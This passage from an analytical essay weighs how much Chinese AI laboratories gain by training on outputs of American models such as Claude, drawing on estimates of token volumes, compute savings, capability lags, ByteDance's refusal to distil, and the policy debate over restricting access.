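| Tülu 3 | about 500 million |
| DeepSeek-R1's SFT data | 4 to 6 billion |
| OpenThoughts | about 10 billion |
| Olmo 3's SFT data | 20 billion |
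| Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges with Claude | 150 to 400 billion |
| Pre-training data of the largest K2 model | 15.1 trillion |

The higher figure for R1, 6.4 billion tokens, comes from *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report attributes the estimate to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives about 4 billion, which agrees better with DeepSeek's own averages. CNAS also says that the text taken from Claude, even divided among three companies, exceeds R1's dataset "by orders of magnitude". But an equal share would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, only 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion estimate. The shares were also far from equal, since DeepSeek accounted for only about 1 percent of the exchanges.

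Lambert's estimate may also count the same text many times, because a coding agent usually sends the whole conversation so far with every request. Suppose again that a task takes 50 requests, and that the conversation grows steadily to 40,000 tokens. The exchanges then average about 20,000 tokens and add up to about a million, but the finished conversation contains only 40,000. On these assumptions, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would contain about 10 billion tokens of distinct text instead of 260 billion.

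A laboratory doesn't necessarily train on everything it collects, either. Lambert says most distillation uses a model to process and refine existing data, which takes many tokens to produce a few good ones. Learning how to use the results is a research problem, because a teacher model's outputs sometimes make a student model worse for no obvious reason. The outputs also become less valuable over time. Lambert thought Claude was an unusually good teacher of agent work in early 2026, but expected other models to catch up within months, as they already had in mathematics.

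### How much computation copying saves

In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI considers whether a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models, combined. A poorer laboratory can try to compensate by inventing better methods, borrowing the leaders' methods, or training on their models' outputs. Epoch AI doubts that the first two close much of the gap, because rich laboratories also invent methods, borrow them and hire people. Training on a stronger model's outputs, by contrast, mainly helps laboratories that are behind.

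Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training computation the Qwen models trained on R1's outputs would have needed to reach the same scores without that training. They would have needed several times as much for GPQA Diamond, a science test, and at least a hundred times as much for MATH.

The two tests' results differ so widely that it would be risky to rely on either. Pre-training improves a model at almost everything, while R1's traces were mostly about mathematics and programming. Imagine a student that, after training on such traces, matches models trained with 100 times its computation in mathematics, 4 times in science, and no more than its own in history. Its developer would still have to pay most of the remaining cost of the largest of these models to match its knowledge of history, even though the mathematics result alone would suggest a saving of 99 percent.

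Epoch AI looked for cases where a distilled model did well across many tests. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the savings from distillation. In the other case, OpenAI's "mini" models may be several times smaller than the models they learned from, judging by their speed, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

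These cases measure different things, and Epoch AI says it isn't clear how either translates into computation. A common approximation helps a little:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. A sixth of the tokens at the same size means a sixth of the computation. A quarter of the weights would mean a quarter of the computation if both models saw the same number of tokens, but developers often train small models for longer, which uses up some of the saving.

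The mini models are also weak evidence about rivals. OpenAI can use its own model's hidden reasoning and full token probabilities, which outsiders usually can't get. Users' votes are sensitive to style, and Epoch AI notes that the mini models do considerably worse on some tests, especially those of factual recall.

Epoch AI makes a "weak" guess that copying narrows a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. If copying narrowed the gap by a factor of four, for example, a 2.5-fold gap would remain. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the saving might not apply to a laboratory's whole budget. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. If final runs took a quarter of the budget and copying made them four times cheaper, total spending would fall by only 19 percent. Copying may also make some experiments unnecessary, but nobody outside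 these companies knows how many.

### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The open models scored 8 points lower on average, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If copying did not help, one might expect laboratories with far less computation to fall steadily further behind.

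Most other estimates are longer. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used nine benchmarks, two of which developers could not have trained on. The British figure comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose results Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 465*. The two most recent estimates are on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

| What was compared | Published in 2026 | Lag |
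|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks (CAISI) | May | 8 months |
| Cybersecurity (UK institute) | July | 4 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs (Epoch AI) | September | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October | 6 to 7 months |

The autumn figures cover individual skills, so they don't show that the general lag has grown since May. The British institute found that the lag in cybersecurity was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and had since shrunk.

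Followers would stay a steady few months behind if they trained on each new American model's outputs soon after its release. They would also lag steadily if they had a constant fraction of the leaders' computing power, and Epoch AI leans toward this explanation. They may also be learning from the leaders' ideas without training on the leaders' outputs. Several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1.

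A short lag also limits which models a rival could have copied. Collecting a model's outputs and training on them takes time, and Epoch AI assumes about three months for the training run alone. Lambert argues from the timing that Anthropic's Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, although the White House accused Moonshot of using it for K3. If he is right, K3 came close to the American models without training on the outputs of the strongest one, though it could still have learned a good deal from older versions of Claude.

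### A start or the main cause

Lambert and Zyphra researcher Beren Millidge both think copied text mostly helps start the training process, and RL produces the rest of the improvement. Lambert therefore expects copying to matter less than it did when SFT provided most of the improvement over a base model.

Millidge also objects to the idea that only Chinese laboratories copy. American laboratories pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars for experts' written solutions and reasoning, which he considers distillation from people. He says Chinese laboratories distil from American models instead because it is much cheaper. China has plenty of experts who could do the same work, so he expects that losing access to American models would not slow its laboratories much.

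Both men work at organisations that train on other models' outputs, so they know the methods well but also have reason to defend them. Their main argument is consistent with how DeepSeek built R1. Millidge's claim that getting the first successes is "rarely the actual bottleneck" in RL is less certain. It is plausible for a very large base model that already solves some of its practice problems, but in the agent experiments by Raoof and colleagues, RL barely improved an 8B model until the model had learned to imitate a teacher. The claim is probably also weaker for longer tasks, because a model new to a long task may never finish it.

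Anthropic takes the opposite view, saying in a passage quoted by Interconnects that competitors can acquire powerful abilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost". CNAS agrees, and argues more generally that a student model with a better start learns more from RL, and that its improved answers can go into the next model's pre-training, so gains build on one another. Copying also saves scarce Chinese chips, because the American company's computers generate the text. Once one Chinese laboratory has trained a model on Claude's outputs and published the weights, other laboratories can learn from that model without accessing Claude.

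CNAS's main evidence is the companies' own behaviour. These are skilled, well-funded firms in a fierce market, and if copying were not worthwhile, "it would be a remarkable strategic error". That inference is reasonable, but it shows only that the firms expect copying to be worth the money, and they would not need to expect much. At $30 per million tokens, the price Thompson gives for text written by OpenAI's Sol, Lambert's 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost $4.5 million to $12 million. CNAS puts the cost of a large training run at hundreds of millions of dollars. A firm could sensibly spend a few percent of that on a modest improvement, or on finding out whether copying brings any. Copying also carries legal and reputational risks, but a company in Beijing may not have expected either to be large.

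CNAS offers three other kinds of evidence. A researcher at Fudan University said Chinese companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that copying is widespread. Epoch AI's measurements show that distilled models do better on particular benchmarks. Finally, China has few companies that sell expert-written data or RL environments, which suggests its laboratories get this material from American models.

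The newsletter Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, confirms the shortage of data companies but draws a different conclusion. One team told him it had tried Chinese suppliers and found their data too poor. He regards copying as a quick fix for missing data, and thinks a domestic data industry would be fairly easy to build once there was demand. Losing access to American models would then be a temporary setback. That seems right for simple data, but experts in advanced physics or law are expensive everywhere, and an industry can take years to reach the quality that the American laboratories buy.

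The same author expected independent laboratories such as Moonshot to copy the most, because laboratories inside large companies have data from other parts of the business. Anthropic's later accusations suggest the opposite, since it attributed about three quarters of the exchanges in the September report to Alibaba. Either Claude's text is valuable even to a rich company, or usage data from shops and phones is a poor substitute for worked solutions.

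### Measuring before restricting

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that governments should find out how much copying contributes to rivals' progress before they write strong rules against it. He doesn't consider copying theft of a model, since the copier never obtains the weights. He prefers action against false accounts and evasion of access controls, which can break existing law regardless of how useful the outputs are. He worries that broad new rights over model outputs would protect the leading companies from legitimate competitors, including American makers of open models.

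He suggests that CAISI study four questions:

- whether copying materially improves dangerous abilities
- whether it passes on a model's safeguards or strips them away
- whether existing open models would give a copier the same help
- which kinds of access to a model matter most

In the experiments with small student models, training on text from R1 or an open 14B Qwen model often worked as well as training on text from a closed American model. If the same were true of large students, blocking access to Claude would achieve little.

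Sokhansanj's example is DeepSeek, which made far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax but still builds some of China's best models. Lambert also doubts that those exchanges had much effect, and thinks they probably came from a small team that most of the company didn't know about. But the example is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic counted only the exchanges it detected on its own service. The American agencies have since accused DeepSeek of collecting text from several companies' models over a longer period, and DeepSeek could also have learned from other Chinese models.

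One of his premises has also become less certain. In July he wrote that there was no evidence of copiers obtaining full hidden reasoning, but in September OpenAI and Anthropic both described campaigns that had obtained it. They published little evidence, but if their descriptions are accurate, the copied text was more valuable than he assumed.

CNAS responds to this kind of caution by arguing that policymakers "cannot wait for complete information". Both sides want American companies to share information about suspicious accounts, and they disagree mainly about stronger measures. CNAS wants the president to declare a national emergency and ban American companies from serving designated copiers. It also wants full financial sanctions on Chinese developers that keep copying. The case for these measures depends much more on how much copying helps than the case for sharing information does.

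### The laboratory that reportedly refused

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, is the closest thing to a control group. According to a report cited in TechNode's *Zhang Yiming says ByteDance's Seed team won't rely on AI distillation* (2026), the company's founder told its AI laboratory, Seed, in July that it would not use distillation to improve its models, even if it fell behind for a while. TechNode adds that the report did not describe a companywide ban on all forms of distillation.

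Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* gives a longer history, based on a Chinese journalist's anonymous sources. In April 2023, ByteDance began checking its engineers' use of OpenAI's API and barred GPT's text from its training data. It later compared samples of its own models' outputs with GPT's, partly to catch data workers who had secretly used GPT. Researchers asked for an exception after DeepSeek released R1, again when American laboratories got Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, and a third time after Kimi K3. The third time, they offered to copy only open models, which would have required no false accounts, but Zhang rejected the compromise. Seed is still allowed to distil its own models.

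ByteDance's experience seems to support those who think copying matters. The company banned distilling rival models in 2023, and several smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic has accused of distilling its models now have better models than ByteDance (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*). ByteDance employees see the refusal to distill as one reason the company lags (杨, 2026, *消息称张一鸣反对通过蒸馏手段来提升字节 AI 模型能力*).

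Zhu Wenjia, a member of Seed's management, first explained the decision publicly in December. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) reports that he called distillation the easiest way to release a strong model within a few months, and said that training on a few trillion distilled tokens would quickly raise a model's ability. (At Lambert's rate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million alleged exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens.) Zhu also admitted that ByteDance was clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

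He gave two reasons for refusing anyway. One is that models will do more of their reasoning inside the network instead of in words, leaving less readable reasoning to copy. The other is that copied data hides whether a laboratory's own work is any good. Suppose a team tries two ways of pre-training, and the resulting base models would score 40 and 50 after ordinary fine-tuning. If a large dataset from a stronger model brings both to about 70, the team has a better product but can't tell which method was better. It also doesn't know how the other company made the data, so it has learned less about how to build its next model.

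The ByteDance case is good evidence of what insiders believe. Researchers who had plenty of chips and data kept asking for permission to copy, and a manager who opposes copying agrees that it works quickly. But a company that has fallen behind may also find it attractive to blame its lag on its refusal to cheat.

ByteDance's lag is much weaker evidence of how much copying helps. ByteDance differs from Moonshot and DeepSeek in many ways besides its policy against copying. It is far larger, it succeeded in video generation, and it keeps nearly all its language models closed, which makes it harder for outsiders to measure how far behind they are. A rule against copying also can't remove the AI-written text that is already on the web. Even if refusing to copy did cause part of the lag, one company's example isn't enough to determine how large that part is.

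### Training the same model twice

Measuring the effect directly would require training one model twice under identical conditions, once with the copied data and once without it. According to CNAS, no outsider can do this because the developer has the base model and its training data, while records of the copied text are scattered among several American companies. Two runs at full scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI expects such runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The answer might also soon be out of date, because copiers now use American models to clean data and grade attempts as well as to write examples.

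A Chinese laboratory could run the comparison on its own models, and may already have done so on smaller ones, but it has little reason to publish the result.

Even a perfect experiment would not give a single answer, because the effect of copying depends on what the laboratory would have used instead. In the small experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, a 3B Llama model gained 17.6 points from imitation alone, but dropping imitation from the full recipe of imitation and RL would have lowered its score by only 6.2, because RL made up for much of what the copied text provided. On a long task where RL can't start without examples, imitation alone could add little, yet removing it could lose most of the final score. The effect of removing Claude's text also depends on whether the laboratory replaces it with text from an open model or with nothing.

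Comparing finished models can't show how much progress comes from copying either. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, than on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. This could be because Chinese laboratories copied the skills that are easiest to copy, but it could equally be because they chose to spend limited resources on skills that customers pay for.

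In a joint test by the British AI institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. A model trained on another model's outputs might well be weak in a field where that other model refuses to answer. But Moonshot may instead have trained K3 less in that field, and CAISI warns that its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is uncertain because it rests on one benchmark with 41 tasks.

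Researchers could gather more modest evidence. CNAS recommends controlled experiments at several model sizes, closer study of what Chinese developers tell one another, and a map of the resellers who supply them. The experiments would be most useful if they also included a student model trained on text from open models, since a laboratory that lost access to closed models would probably use open ones instead.

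### What would limit copying

If a frontier model's abilities come mostly from RL, a copier needs computation more than text. Lambert points out that generating attempts takes up most of the computation in RL, and that the model in training has to generate them itself. He calls distillation a shortcut to more compute because a Chinese laboratory that buys text from an American company is using chips it can't buy. But distillation can't replace the chips needed to generate attempts in RL.

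Copying can't supply most of the data for pre-training either, at least at current prices. Zhu relayed industry estimates that the leading laboratories pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them synthetic. 吕 (2026), in *字节跳动回应国产芯片采用进度*, adds that producing 100 trillion usable tokens may require generating about 1,000 trillion, which would cost $30 billion at $30 per million. Smaller models cost much less to use, but even the largest alleged copying campaign would supply only about 2 to 4 percent of the usable total.

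Some followers may not stay short of computing power. 邓 and 张 cite a Bloomberg report that ByteDance was considering capital spending of $70 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027. The company has also pre-trained an open model entirely on Chinese chips. Epoch AI thinks export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production make the gap unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but considers the longer term uncertain.

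Practice tasks and graders are a less reliable barrier to rivals. Lambert says finding good prompts is now often the hardest part of building a dataset, especially when each prompt needs an environment for later RL. The shortage of Chinese data companies adds to the difficulty. But a frontier model can write tasks and tests, and Anthropic says Alibaba was already using Claude to write them. So ordinary access to a model can also help a rival do the RL that copied answers don't replace.

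The leading companies could also stop selling their best models to the public, or offer them only to selected customers. Epoch AI lists this among the things that could stop followers from keeping up. If a copier needs three months to collect a model's text and train on it, the copier will be at least three months behind even if the model goes on sale as soon as it is finished. Withholding the model for six months would increase that gap to at least nine months.

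Withholding a model might achieve less than that arithmetic implies. The developers of OpenThoughts and Olmo have found it very hard to use the strongest models as teachers, and a smaller model often works better. Companies also use unreleased models to write training data for the ones they sell, so rivals who copy the public models would still gain some of the hidden model's skill. According to Interconnected, restricted releases probably wouldn't change much, since not every Chinese laboratory depends on copying.

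Lambert suggests that a company worried about copying could offer a model only inside its own products and not through a programming interface, where automated collection is easiest. He expected some companies to consider this as Chinese competition pushed prices down, but doubted that any leading laboratory would give up its interface soon, because too many customers build software on it.
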